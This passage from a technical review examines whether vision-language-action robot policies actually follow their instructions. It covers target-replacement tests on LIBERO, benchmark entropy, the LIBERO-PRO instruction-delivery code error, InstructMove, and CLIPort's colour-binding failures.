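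Six of the ten checkpoints had large-scale robot or action pre-training before RoboTwin, and the other four did not, as far as their developers report. The six averaged 4.8% and the four averaged 2.5%, so broad pre-training gave little protection on average. G0.5 had the highest success rate across the full benchmark, 40.4%, but followed every instruction in only 1% of the states.

But the effect varied between policies. LingBot-VA followed every instruction in all 10 states of a scene with three colours, and π0.5 did so in 6. On unmodified training tasks, π0.5 moved the blue block first in 15 of 20 runs when asked to, while five other checkpoints never did so in 100 runs. Some policies evidently keep or acquire a link between colour words and objects even when the final demonstrations do not require one. Since Li and colleagues did not test the models before the RoboTwin stage, their results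 don't show how well the others followed instructions beforehand.

A small trial on a real robot supports the same conclusion. *RoboFollow* (2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 attempts with instructions from its training set and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. The two sets involved different combinations of picking and stacking, so harder tasks may explain some of the drop.

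None of these results bears directly on π0.7 used without fine-tuning. The outside studies of target replacement, including one by Jiang and colleagues in six real-world scenes, tested π0.5 and other models. No outside group appears to have published such a test of π0.7. One may soon be possible, because in October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside users through a trial version of its online service, with a waiting list. The most useful test would place the model in a scene where the training data always shows the same task, give it an instruction for a different task, and withhold the subgoal images.

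## What the robot does when told to take a different object in the same scene

If the instruction sets a policy's goal, changing only the instruction should change what the robot tries to do. Target replacement tests this directly. The scene is familiar from training, and the new instruction usually has a familiar form, so the policy is less likely to fail because of strange input than with a blank or scrambled instruction.

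The success rate on the new request cannot distinguish a robot that freezes from one that carries out the original task. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT completed 0.4% of the new requests in LIBERO-CF, but completed the original task in 78.6% of the same trials.

### New requests in LIBERO's scenes

To build LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues took LIBERO's scenes and wrote feasible instructions that the fine-tuning data had rarely or never paired with them. The benchmark has four suites:

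- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in the demonstrations.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) names a different object from the one the robot learned to fetch in that scene.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has longer tasks that involve new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) uses objects that do not appear in the fine-tuning data at all.

The table covers 50 trials of each task. It gives the percentage of trials in which the gripper touched the instructed object, then the percentage in which it touched the original one.

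| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8 / 84.7 | 2.0 / 99.6 | 4.0 / 62.9 | 6.0 / 87.3 | 4.7 / 83.6 |
| π0 | 70.9 / 37.1 | 6.0 / 59.4 | 20.4 / 83.1 | 18.0 / 72.4 | 28.8 / 63.0 |
| π0.5 | 39.3 / 61.3 | 11.4 / 68.8 | 51.6 / 58.4 | 20.7 / 74.0 | 30.8 / 65.6 |

On average, each of the three policies touched the original object at least twice as often as the one it was told to take. The gap was wider for completed tasks. π0 completed the instructed task in 9.6% of trials and the original task in 45.0%. For π0.5, the rates were 13.2% and 60.9%.

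On CF-Spatial, however, π0 touched the instructed object about twice as often as the original one. X-VLA, which Fang and colleagues tested separately, completed the instructed task in 47.6% of CF-Long trials and the original task in only 9.1%, but it never completed the instructed task on CF-Object. So how often a robot does the original task instead depends on both the policy and the kind of request.

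Some of the paired figures add up to more than 100% because the gripper can touch both objects in one trial. Zhang and colleagues used a stricter measure when they reran three of the suites with π0.5. For tasks that require grasping, they counted only the first object the gripper closed on. This was the requested object in 30.3% of trials on CF-Spatial, 7.4% on CF-Object and 15.5% on CF-OOD. All three figures are lower than the corresponding contact rates, so the contact rate somewhat overstates how often π0.5 chose the right object. Their success rates were within half a percentage point of the original study's, which shows that the failures are reproducible.

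### World-action models and real robots

Jiang and colleagues ran target replacement on LIBERO-Object and in six real scenes. In simulation, they asked for each of the other movable objects in the scene in turn. They recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach or handle, and whether it completed the task. Each pair in the table gives the percentage of trials for the instructed object, then for the original one.

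| Policy | Setting | Attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | LIBERO-Object | 13.0 / 86.5 | 11.5 / 69.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | LIBERO-Object | 1.3 / 96.5 | 0.5 / 90.9 |
| FastWAM | LIBERO-Object | 0.5 / 98.3 | 0.0 / 95.0 |
| LingBot-VA | LIBERO-Object | 1.8 / 96.3 | 1.3 / 84.4 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 / 80.8 | 5.8 / 74.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 / 94.2 | 3.3 / 90.8 |

FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which learn to predict future images, but this training did not make them follow the new request. A policy can learn to predict accurately what will happen as the arm reaches for the ketchup without learning to reach for the milk when told to.

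Fang and colleagues got much better results from π0.5 on a real robot. In each scene, they fine-tuned it on 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two alternatives. In the four scenes where π0.5 had to choose among three objects, they told it to do an alternative task in 80 trials. It went for the requested object in 51 of them, the familiar object in 19, and the third object in 10.

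The results varied greatly between scenes. With cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, π0.5 reached for the requested alternative in 19 of 20 trials. With three identical cups, it took the familiar middle one in 15 of 20 trials that asked for the left or right cup. Another scene had three identical cans of corn: the familiar one on the table, and two rarely demonstrated ones, on a plate and in a bowl. All seven wrong choices there were the other rarely demonstrated can. Fang and colleagues treat these errors as signs of a vision shortcut too, but a policy that fell back on the scene's usual task would have taken the can on the table.

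The single demonstrations may explain part of the difference from Jiang and colleagues' results. But π0.5 also picked up a Rubik's cube in 5 of 10 trials and a toy basketball in 6 of 10, though its fine-tuning data included no demonstrations of either. Fang and colleagues moved the objects between trials and started from a version of π0.5 trained on DROID, a large and varied dataset of real-robot recordings. Any of these choices could have made the model less likely to associate a scene with a single task.

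In longer tasks, the robot could also return to its original routine partway through. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When they asked for only the apple, it often added the banana too, and when they reversed the order, it often still began with the apple.

### Changed objects and changed destinations

*LIBERO-Plus*, one of two other studies that ran similar tests on LIBERO, replaced the target object in LIBERO-Object instructions, and success fell almost to zero. In individual trials it describes, the robot fetched the alphabet soup when told to take the butter, and the butter when told to take the tomato sauce. The robot carried out the original task in nearly all the trials that the researchers inspected, but they did not count how often this happened overall.

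Hou and Zhao changed one part of the instruction at a time to see which parts π0.5 could follow. They wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and ran each 20 times. π0.5 completed 93.8% of trials on the 40 original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones.

| What changed | Tasks | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Object to pick up | 38 | 223 of 760 (29.3%) |
| Destination | 13 | 0 of 260 |
| Description of which bowl | 5 | 11 of 100 (11.0%) |
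| Action (opening a drawer) | 3 | 19 of 60 (31.7%) |

Hou and Zhao conclude that π0.5 partly understands object names but almost completely ignores destinations. The claim about object names is doubtful. Success with a changed object ranged from 0% to 80% across tasks. It was 1.9% on Spatial, where the robot had to take a ramekin or a box of cookies instead of a bowl, and 37.7% on Object. Hou and Zhao acknowledge that a new request may happen to match a pattern from training.

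Such matches are likely in LIBERO-Object because every target stood in one of the same two places during training. If the requested item is in its usual place in the new scene, a policy can succeed by repeating the movement it learned for that item. Zhang and colleagues chose scenes to rule this out, and in those scenes π0.5 almost never closed its gripper on the requested object. Much of the 37.7% may therefore come from requested objects being in their usual places.

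The zero for destinations is more striking, but Hou and Zhao scored the robot only on the new task, so their results don't show what it did instead.

They also tested π0, π0-FAST and SmolVLA, which completed between 2.7% and 8.6% of trials on the new tasks. These versions completed fewer than half of the trials on the original tasks, so it's hard to know how many of their failures involved language.

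### Could the robot lack the skill?

The demonstrations never showed most of these objects as targets in these scenes. A policy might therefore represent the request correctly but be unable to produce the arm movements needed to fulfil it. If so, target replacement would measure motor skill as well as instruction following.

The contact rates rule out the simplest version of this objection, because a robot that was trying to get the milk but grasped badly would at least reach towards it. OpenVLA-OFT touched the original object in 99.6% of CF-Object trials and the requested one in 2.0%. LIBERO-Object also includes a task with demonstrations for each alternative item, so the robot had been trained to grasp them in other scenes.

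Jiang and colleagues' simulation results support the same conclusion. When π0.5 attempted the instructed pickup, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the original. However, its attempts at the instructed pickup were rare and may have been the easy ones. On the real robot, it completed only about half of its attempts at the instructed object but 92% of those at the original, so lack of skill probably explains some of the failures there.

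A subtler version of the objection is that fine-tuning never taught the skill of steering the arm to a new place in a familiar scene. To test how much the original object interfered, Fang and colleagues removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions.

| Policy | Touched instructed object, before → after | Completed instructed task, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
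| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

The same networks, with no new training, completed twice as many of the requested tasks. So in many of the earlier failures, the policy must have been able to make the requested movement but made a different one. The test reveals little about the 60% of trials that still failed. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the instructed object in less than a third of trials, which could reflect a lack of skill or a habit of reaching for where the original object used to be.

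The gain does not prove that the policies were following the instruction once the distraction was gone, because with fewer objects on the table, a robot that grasps whatever is available will touch the right one more often. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) describes a test in which the table held a single object and the instruction named a different one. The policies grasped the object almost regardless of the instruction. The removal test is therefore good evidence that the policies had the skill, but weaker evidence that they used the instruction to choose the target. Naming several of the remaining objects in turn, with the original still absent, would test the second point.

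Methods that adjust a policy only while it is running, such as Fang and colleagues' counterfactual action guidance, also reveal skills the policy has but doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues tested another such method on π0.5, without changing the network's weights. In CF-Object trials, it raised the share in which π0.5 first grasped the requested object from 7.4% to 28.4%, and the success rate from 5.6% to 12.8%.

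The objection is stronger for destinations. Every Spatial demonstration ends with the bowl on the plate, so π0.5 may not know how to put it on the stove in those scenes. But it also failed all 20 trials of the one changed destination on Goal, where the demonstrations do include placing the bowl on the stove. Hou and Zhao found that 56 demonstrations of a single new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%. The movement was evidently easy to learn, but the policy may not have been able to perform it before those demonstrations.

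*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) more cleanly separates the ability to grasp an object from the ability to find the requested one, using a simulated table with five objects. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training and in the other two during testing, so every object and region was familiar but the pairing was new. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44% to 0%. It still grasped some object in 31% of trials, down from 57%, but its arm ended near the requested one in only 2%, down from 100%.

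Lack of skill became the main problem when Emukpere and colleagues scattered the objects over the whole table. SmolVLA then grasped anything at all in only 12% of trials, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations made no meaningful difference. If a robot can hardly pick anything up, a low score on the requested object is little evidence about whether it follows instructions. This problem doesn't apply to the policies in LIBERO-CF, which handled the original objects well in the same trials.

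### What the four views predict

If the scene determines the task, the robot should go to the original object whatever it is told to take. OpenVLA-OFT, GR00T N1.7 and both world-action models come close to this on Object. π0's preference for the requested objects on CF-Spatial does not fit this explanation.

If the instruction selects a memorized behaviour, the robot should sometimes go to a third object that happens to stand where the requested one used to be. On CF-Object, π0 touched neither the instructed nor the original object in at least 35% of trials, and π0.5 in at least 20%, so some of these trials could be such errors. The memorized behaviour can also lead the arm to the original object, if that object is in the requested one's usual place, so a high rate of contact with the original object does not prove that the policy ignored the instruction.

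Jiang and colleagues' results for π0.5 are harder to reconcile with retrieval. The policy attempted either the instructed object or the original one in 99.5% of trials, so it almost never tried a third. Yet in Zhang and colleagues' scenes, π0.5 mostly went to the requested item's usual place, where a different object stood. Different versions of the policy or different ways of classifying an approach might explain the conflict.

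If the network represents the request too weakly to control the arm, the robot should choose the original object when it is present and choose the requested object more often after the original is removed. The results of the removal test match this prediction, but a policy that ignores the request and grasps whatever remains could also produce them. The weak-representation explanation therefore still depends on evidence from inside the network, such as the probes that recovered the requested object's name.

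If broad training data solves the problem, policies with more varied training should switch to the instructed object more often. π0.5 learned from a much wider mix of data than π0 but touched the instructed object only slightly more often on LIBERO-CF, 30.8% of the time against 28.8%. However, both had gone through the same narrow fine-tuning, which may have hidden any advantage π0.5 had before it. The Rubik's cube and the basketball are better evidence for broad training data, because π0.5 could pick them up on request only by drawing on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

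## Whether the benchmarks can show instruction following at all

Target replacement is informative because it pairs a familiar scene with an instruction that never accompanied it in training. The standard benchmarks mostly leave out such pairs. A high score on these benchmarks is evidence of instruction following only to the extent that the policy could not have inferred the task from the images.

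### How much of the task the images reveal

Conditional entropy puts a number on this. If the tasks in a scene s have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on in the training data, the uncertainty about the task T that remains once the policy has seen the scene is

H(T | s) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This gives 0 bits for a scene with one task and 3.32 bits for a scene with ten equally likely tasks.

According to Chen and colleagues, H(T | s), the uncertainty about the task once the scene is known, is about zero for LIBERO's Spatial, Object and Long suites. Only the Goal suite, whose ten tasks share one scene, requires the instruction to identify the task. If all 40 tasks are equally frequent and each scene outside Goal has exactly one task, H(T | s) averages 3.32 / 4 = 0.83 bits across the four suites. Identifying one of 40 tasks takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits, so the images supply about 84% of the information.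 A policy that moved perfectly but never saw the text could score 100% on three suites and 10% on Goal, for an average of 77.5%. Developers usually report this four-suite average, and at most 22.5 points of it can depend on the instruction.

Judging a benchmark requires knowing how often each task occurs in a scene, as well as how many tasks there are. Suppose nine in ten demonstrations at a table show a cup going into the sink, and the rest show it going into a cupboard. There are two tasks, but the entropy is only 0.47 bits. A policy that always chose the sink would score 90% if the test requests came in the same proportions, and 50% if they were evenly split.

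### Policies that never saw an instruction

Researchers can measure the problem more directly by training a policy without instructions and seeing how well it does. Lian and colleagues did this three times. On every LIBERO suite except Goal, their policy scored close to one trained with instructions.

Another experiment used 24 tabletop tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, performed by a simulated humanoid robot. The policy without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials and the ordinary version in 47.8%. Comparing two policies on these tasks would therefore reveal almost nothing about how well they use language. Both versions failed more than half the time, so most of the room for improvement is probably in the robot's movements.

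In the third, the policy learned from two large collections of real-robot recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal, using images without instructions. Its training loss was 0.13, against 0.08 with instructions. That is over 60% higher, so the instructions did help predict the movements, although Lian and colleagues call the two values comparable. The policy almost never succeeded when tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose images look different from the recordings. They take this as key evidence for the vision shortcut, but the failure of a policy given only images cannot show that ordinary policies rely on images too. An ordinary policy built on the same framework scored 55.2% in SimplerEnv, which suggests that it gained a great deal from the instructions.

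Policies can identify MetaWorld's easy tasks without an instruction about as readily as they can RoboCasa's. In Grant and colleagues' tests, SmolVLA still scored 82% on the easy MetaWorld tasks when the instruction was blank.

### Replacing the sentence with a number

Even on Goal, where a policy needs the text, it may not need to understand the words. In *TurboVLA*, Xie, Yao and colleagues (2026) introduced a small policy (0.2 billion parameters) with no large language model. They trained one version with written instructions, one without any language, and one that received only a learned code for each task. They tested each LIBERO task 50 times.

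The version with written instructions averaged 97.6%, the one with task codes 96.6%, and the one without language 68.5%. The version without language scored 99.8% on Object, and its score fell most on Goal.

A task code has no part that stands for "bowl" or "stove", and there is no code for a task that the policy has not learned. Yet on Goal, the policy scored 97.2% with codes and 98.2% with sentences. The suite therefore requires only a signal that tells its ten tasks apart, and a policy could use each sentence as such a label, as in instruction-keyed retrieval. LIBERO had already found that labels such as "Task 5" worked as well as sentences on Long, where the images reveal the task. The Goal result is stronger evidence that labels are enough, because the images there do not reveal the task.

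Xie and colleagues conclude from the remaining gap that real instructions guide a policy better than bare task identity. But the gap is one percentage point, or about 20 trials in 2,000, and most of that difference came from Long. Chance or ordinary variation between training runs could explain it. A high score on Object can also be weak evidence of instruction following. TurboVLA scored 100% on that suite, but in Zhang and colleagues' target-replacement test it went to the original task's place in all 100 trials.

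### Millions of recordings, a few hundred sentences

The limited variety of instructions in the training data is a related weakness. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) counts the different instructions in several popular robot datasets. For comparison, it includes ALFRED and SCOUT, two robotics datasets that put more emphasis on language and that developers rarely use to train VLA models.

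| Dataset | Instructions | Different instructions | Share | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 0.02% | 49 |
| BridgeData | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1.4% | 1,189 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 0.2% | 74 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 1.8% | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 1.7% | 79 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 79.9% | 2,627 |
| SCOUT | 23,000 | 8,795 | 39.4% | 1,631 |

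In all five VLA datasets, fewer than 2% of the instructions are unique. This is less bad than it sounds, because imitation learning needs many recordings of each task. LIBERO has 50 for each of its 130 tasks, so the share would be only 2% even if every task had its own sentence.

The small vocabularies and fixed combinations of words are more worrying. Instructions in RT-1 often tell the robot to pick up a banana but never to move one, so the noun alone predicts the verb. Fewer than 1% of the instructions in the audit contain a negation. A policy trained on such data rarely has to interpret a new sentence and could do well by memorizing a list of instructions.

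Repetitive language is a different problem from scenes that let a policy infer the task without the instruction. Goal has only ten instructions, but a policy needs each one to know which task to do. Wanna and colleagues examined the text without the images or movements, so their audit cannot show how predictable the instructions were from the scene. It also does not test whether more varied wording would make a robot follow instructions better.

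### The LIBERO-PRO error

A benchmark can also fail because of a programming mistake. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues documented one in LIBERO-PRO, which Zhou and colleagues had built to expose memorization on LIBERO.

Each LIBERO task has a definition file that contains the scene, the goal and the instruction. To change an instruction, LIBERO-PRO generates a new file with the new wording in its language field. But the released evaluation code read the instruction from the file's name, which still gave the original wording. The policy therefore received the original instruction, while the simulator checked whether it had completed the changed task.

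Suppose the original task was to fetch the salad dressing and the new one was to fetch the milk, but the instruction still said "salad dressing". A policy that followed every instruction would fetch the dressing and fail. It would score about zero, as would a policy that ignored all text.

| Test | Instruction the policy received | Task the simulator checked | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
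| Original task | Original, as intended | Original | None |
| New appearance | Original, as intended | Original | None |
| Positions swapped | Original, as intended | Original | None |
| Reworded instruction | Original instead of reworded | Original | The test cannot detect sensitivity to wording |
| New task | Original instead of new | New | An obedient policy fails |

Several of Zhou and colleagues' claims still hold. Their criticism that LIBERO's test tasks nearly repeat its training tasks does not depend on the code. Their results for moved objects also hold, because the instruction was supposed to stay the same in those tests. They reported that π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time on Goal with moved objects, and Chen and colleagues got 34.2%.

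When Chen and colleagues delivered the right instructions, π0.5 scored between 11.0% and 53.0% on the new tasks, depending on the suite. The earlier near-zero scores are therefore not evidence that policies fail to follow instructions. The corrected scores are still far below π0.5's scores on the original tasks, so the conclusion that policies handle new tasks badly is correct, but the evidence for it now comes from the corrected tests.

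Zhou and colleagues described the policies as severely sensitive to small changes in wording, but also attributed their apparent stability under changed instructions to overfitting. The test supports neither claim, because it never gave the policies the new wording. In the corrected test, rewording lowered π0.5's score by less than two percentage points in every suite.

The demonstration in which the arm fetched the salad dressing when told "fdsgfdsgsd" is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues do not list it among the affected tests, but if the nonsense string went through the same language field, the policy would have received the original instruction and been expected to follow the same path. The broader point does not depend on this demonstration, because Fang and colleagues found in separate tests that OpenVLA-OFT needs no instruction on Object.

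Chen and colleagues report that the benchmark's maintainers acknowledged the error in their public code repository and recommended reading the instruction from the language field instead. Chen and colleagues made that change for the two affected tests. They left out LIBERO-PRO's fifth type of change, a new environment, because the public release lacks the scene files for it.

The scripted program they ran on the new Object tasks also confirms the repair. It took its target object from the delivered instruction, so if the old instruction had still been getting through, it would have fetched the wrong items and failed. It completed 90 of 100 trials, while π0.5 scored 11.0% on the same tasks. The program had perfect knowledge of the scene, though, so its score is not a fair standard for a policy that has to find the objects in camera images.

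The faulty code may have affected other studies. The full code was released on 5 October 2025, eleven months before Chen and colleagues' paper, according to the release notes in LIBERO-PRO's *hf libero pro*, a page for an installable copy of the benchmark. Grant and colleagues repeat the finding that success falls to about 0% on every suite when the instruction asks for an untrained task. This finding comes from the faulty new-task test, but they cite it only as background to their own experiments. Hou and Zhao also cite LIBERO-PRO, but they wrote and tested their own tasks. Zheng and colleagues, who ran LIBERO-PRO on π0.5, probably delivered the right instructions. Their average of 25.2% on new tasks is close to the 25.6% in the corrected results and would be very unlikely if the policy had received the original instructions.

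For other papers, the scores alone may not show whether a result comes from the faulty code or from a policy that ignores its text. Either would typically produce normal success rates with reworded instructions and almost no success on new tasks. Readers can tell the two apart only if the researchers state exactly what text reached the policy.

### Benchmarks that make the text necessary

One remedy is to use the same starting scene for many tasks, which limits how well a policy can score if it ignores the instruction. Hou and Zhao do this in LangGap, but fine-tuning on the benchmark can remove that limit. They attribute π0.5's 90% success after training on a single new task to memorization.

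*InstructMove* instead generates many scenes, each with several possible targets. Its developers define an episode by its starting state, its objects and destinations, the instruction ℓ, the intended goal g* and the set G of goals that the robot could plausibly carry out. They require that

|G| ≥ 2, g* ∈ G, and only g* matches ℓ.

The benchmark has four kinds of task. In the first, the robot must pick up a named type of object from among six types. In the second, it must choose among three objects of the same type by colour, size, shape or material. In the third, it must choose between two objects of the same type by their position relative to a reference object. In the fourth, it must choose both an object and a destination.

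Having two plausible goals in a scene is not enough by itself to show whether a policy follows instructions. A LIBERO-Object scene usually holds several items that the robot could put in the basket. Yet a policy that has never seen an instruction can score 99.6% on LIBERO-Object, because the training demonstrations for a given scene always chose the same item. *InstructMove* avoids this by using each object about equally often in its demonstrations and testing the policy on new layouts.

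The developers fine-tuned four policies on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each in 100 new episodes. They recorded whether the gripper came close to the instructed object and whether it lifted that object. The table gives both percentages, in that order. The last row gives the chance of picking the right object at random from the objects of the types being compared.

| Policy | Type of object | Colour, size, shape or material | Position |
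|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 |
| π0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 |
| Motus (a world-action model) | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 |
| Random choice | 17 | 33 | 50 |

A benchmark should score the choice of object separately from success. GR00T N1.7 approached the right type of object in 76% of episodes but lifted it in only 17%, so its success rate alone would greatly understate how responsive it was to language. It is just as important to compare scores with a random baseline. A policy could score 50% for position by approaching one of the two candidates at random, so that score need not mean it partly understood the instruction. Even this baseline is approximate, because the gripper may pass close to more than one object.

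The developers also kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction. π0.5 approached the original target in 74 scenes when told to take it, and another visible object in 72 scenes when told to take that one. If it had ignored the text and approached the same object both times in each scene, the two numbers would have added up to at most 100. They add up to 146, so in at least 46 scenes it approached whichever of the two objects it was told to take.

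On LIBERO-Object, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that π0.5 attempted the new target in only 13% of trials. The two studies differ in their robots, objects and scoring, but the comparison supports the idea that narrow demonstrations cause much of the problem. Just 100 demonstrations per task were enough when the scene did not reveal the target.

In the same test, the instruction could redirect π0.5's grasp but did not reliably stop it from grasping. When the instruction was blank, contained only the word "object" or named something absent, the gripper still approached an object in at least 99 of 100 scenes and lifted one in 64 to 66.

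*InstructMove* trains and tests policies on the same kinds of task with similar sentence templates, so its scores cannot separate general instruction following from practice on the benchmark. It also does not show that simulated scores predict performance on real robots, though its training data does seem to transfer to them. In 50 real trials with similar-looking distractors, π0.5 reached the named object 19 times after training on 200 real demonstrations, 26 times after 200 simulated ones with more varied objects, and 34 times after 2,000 simulated and 200 real ones.

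### What a valid test must contain

- Several tasks that the robot can physically carry out from the same starting scene. A scripted program that receives the same instruction can confirm this.
- Training data in which the scene does not predict the request, if the aim is to find out whether a policy can learn to follow instructions. To find out whether it can overcome a habit, researchers need the opposite: a scene with one familiar task and an instruction for another.
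- The score of a policy trained without instructions, or at least the score expected from choosing at random.
- New combinations of familiar words, because a policy can pass a test with a fixed list of sentences by treating each one as a task number.
- A log of the exact text that reached the policy in each trial.
- Separate records of which object the robot approached, whether it completed the instructed task, and whether it completed the original task or some other one.

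## Errors over colours, objects and spatial relations

A robot can respond to its instruction and still act on the wrong object. In *InstructMove*, π0.5 usually went to the kind of object it was told to pick up. But when asked for a "yellow lemon" it went for a yellow lotion bottle, and when asked for a "stubby sharpener" it went for a cube-shaped object. It may have matched only part of the description. Attribute binding means matching a property such as colour to the right object when several are present. Relations such as "left of" pose a similar problem, because the robot has to work out which object is to the left of the other.

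In 18 of 100 trials, π0.5 did not reach the requested kind of object. In 15 of those 18, it lifted an object that shared an obvious feature with the target, such as its colour or shape. This fits a binding error, but each scene contained five wrong objects, and the paper does not give the chance that one picked at random would share such a feature.

### CLIPort's "what" and "where" pathways

The problem is older than VLA models. *CLIPORT* (2021) describes a policy built on CLIP, a network trained on millions of captioned web images to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. CLIPort takes a top-down view of a table as input, and with each action it picks something up at one point and puts it down at another.

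To decide where to pick, a network scores every pixel (u, v), given the image o and the instruction ℓ, and the policy takes the highest score:

pick point = argmax over (u, v) of Q_pick(u, v | o, ℓ)

To choose where to place the object, the policy crops a square of the image around the pick point. Two more networks turn the crop and the full image into features. The policy then compares the crop, at 36 rotations, with every location in the image and selects the best match.

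Each of these networks has two pathways. The "where" pathway starts untrained and learns precise positioning from colour and depth images, without any language. The "what" pathway uses CLIP's image network, whose weights stay fixed, and CLIP's text network, which turns the whole instruction into one list of 1,024 numbers. The policy compresses that list to a shorter one, g, and multiplies it with the visual features v(x) at every location x:

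v′(x) = v(x) ⊙ g

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists number by number, which strengthens features that the location and the instruction share. The network does this at three layers and mixes in features from the "where" pathway.

Every location gets the same g. For "put the red block in the blue bowl", g has to encode both colours, both nouns, and which colour goes with which noun.

### Colours that were missing from the demonstrations

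In CLIPort's simulated training tasks, objects could be yellow, brown, grey, cyan, red, green or blue. Some tests replaced the first four colours with orange, purple, pink and white. The researchers also trained the "where" pathway alone as a baseline, to measure how well a policy can do by repeating the most likely actions. This baseline averaged about 50 points out of 100 on familiar colours and scored 99.9 on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where ring size alone determines each move.

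The table shows scores for putting blocks of a named colour into bowls of a named colour, after 1,000 demonstrations per task.

| Policy | Familiar colours | Unfamiliar colours |
|---|---|---|
| "Where" pathway alone, no language | 64.7 | 18.7 |
| CLIPort, trained on this task | 100 | 25.0 |
| CLIPort, trained on ten tasks | 100 | 45.8 |
| CLIPort, with the new colours in the nine other tasks | – | 75.7 |

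A CLIPort policy trained on this task alone scored perfectly with familiar colours but only 6.3 points above the language-free baseline with unfamiliar ones. CLIP's web training data included the word "pink", but that was not enough to make the robot pick up a pink block.

The score rose from 45.8 to 75.7 when the other nine tasks included the new colours, although the block-and-bowl demonstrations still did not. The policy had evidently transferred what it learned about pink from one task to another. The same change raised the score in five of the six tasks that varied colour. In the sixth, separating piles, the score fell from 62.8 to 59.8.

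These results don't show how much of the difficulty came from the words. The language-free baseline also dropped, from 64.7 to 18.7, so unfamiliar colours can disrupt a policy that receives no instruction. CLIPort's extra training included both the word "pink" and pink objects, and either could have helped.

The researchers noticed a small shortcut on a real robot. In the only demonstration with yellow blocks, the blocks went into a blue bowl, and it was then hard to get the robot to put yellow blocks anywhere else. One or two demonstrations of a coloured block going into different bowls were enough to make the policy attend to the instruction.

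### Familiar words in new combinations

CLIPort also did poorly on new combinations of familiar concepts in *Programmatically Grounded, Compositionally Generalizable Robotic Manipulation* (2023). It scored at most 24.0 when packing a familiar shape into a box of a familiar colour, and at most 13.7 when the instruction identified the box by its location. It reached 48.1 on sorting piles by location, but the language-free baseline had scored about the same on the original pile task.

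*Learning Neuro-symbolic Programs for Language Guided Robot Manipulation* (2022) found CLIPort inaccurate at choosing both which object to move and where to put it, on data that included spatial relations. The researchers say CLIPort also depends heavily on spatially consistent images, so language may not be the only cause. In *Grounding Object Relations in Language-Conditioned Robotic Manipulation with Semantic-Spatial Reasoning* (2023), CLIPort handled relations better when a separate module marked the relevant objects in the image, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding those objects.

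Current policies still have trouble with such combinations. For *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) fine-tuned policies on 1,200 demonstrations with a real robot arm, withholding particular pairings of a description and an object. For example, the policies learned "upside-down" with a striped cup, and learned to move an upside-down white cup when told only to move a white cup. In the test, they had to move the upside-down white cup with an upright one beside it. VIMA-Bench, an earlier simulated benchmark, similarly withholds pairings of objects and textures.

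The three policies that completed the full set of tests succeeded in 67.5% to 73.3% of trials with familiar pairings and 40.7% to 52.0% with withheld ones. The researchers repeated some of the withheld scenes with a direct instruction that required the same movement but no spatial reasoning. The policies then succeeded in 81.7% to 89.2% of trials, an improvement of 28.3 to 40.0 percentage points. The direct instructions had an advantage because they had appeared in training, but the gap persisted when the researchers reworded both kinds of instruction.

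All three policies failed every object-counting trial that used a withheld pairing, almost always by not moving at all. On the other tasks, most errors involved the wrong object or the wrong final arrangement.

Spatial relations seem harder than object names. *InstructMove* tested π0.5 on object categories left out of its fine-tuning data, and the policy reached the right object in 81 of 100 trials, about as often as with familiar categories. When the instruction identified one of two similar objects by its position, π0.5 did no better than chance, although that test used a different robot arm.

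### Why "red block, blue bowl" can match the wrong picture

One proposed cause is the way CLIP matches text to images. It turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the match by how closely they point in the same direction. Suppose the text network simply added up one list for each word:

f("red block, blue bowl") = red + block + blue + bowl

f("blue block, red bowl") = blue + block + red + bowl

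The sums are identical, so both captions match every image equally well. Researchers call this kind of representation a bag of words because it keeps the words but not their order. To tell the captions apart, the network would need separate features for combinations such as "red block" and "blue bowl".

If a robot is told to put the red block in the blue bowl, and the table also holds a blue block and a red bowl, a bag of words gives all four objects the same score, because each matches one colour word and one noun. A policy that has learned to pick up only blocks still has to guess between the two blocks.

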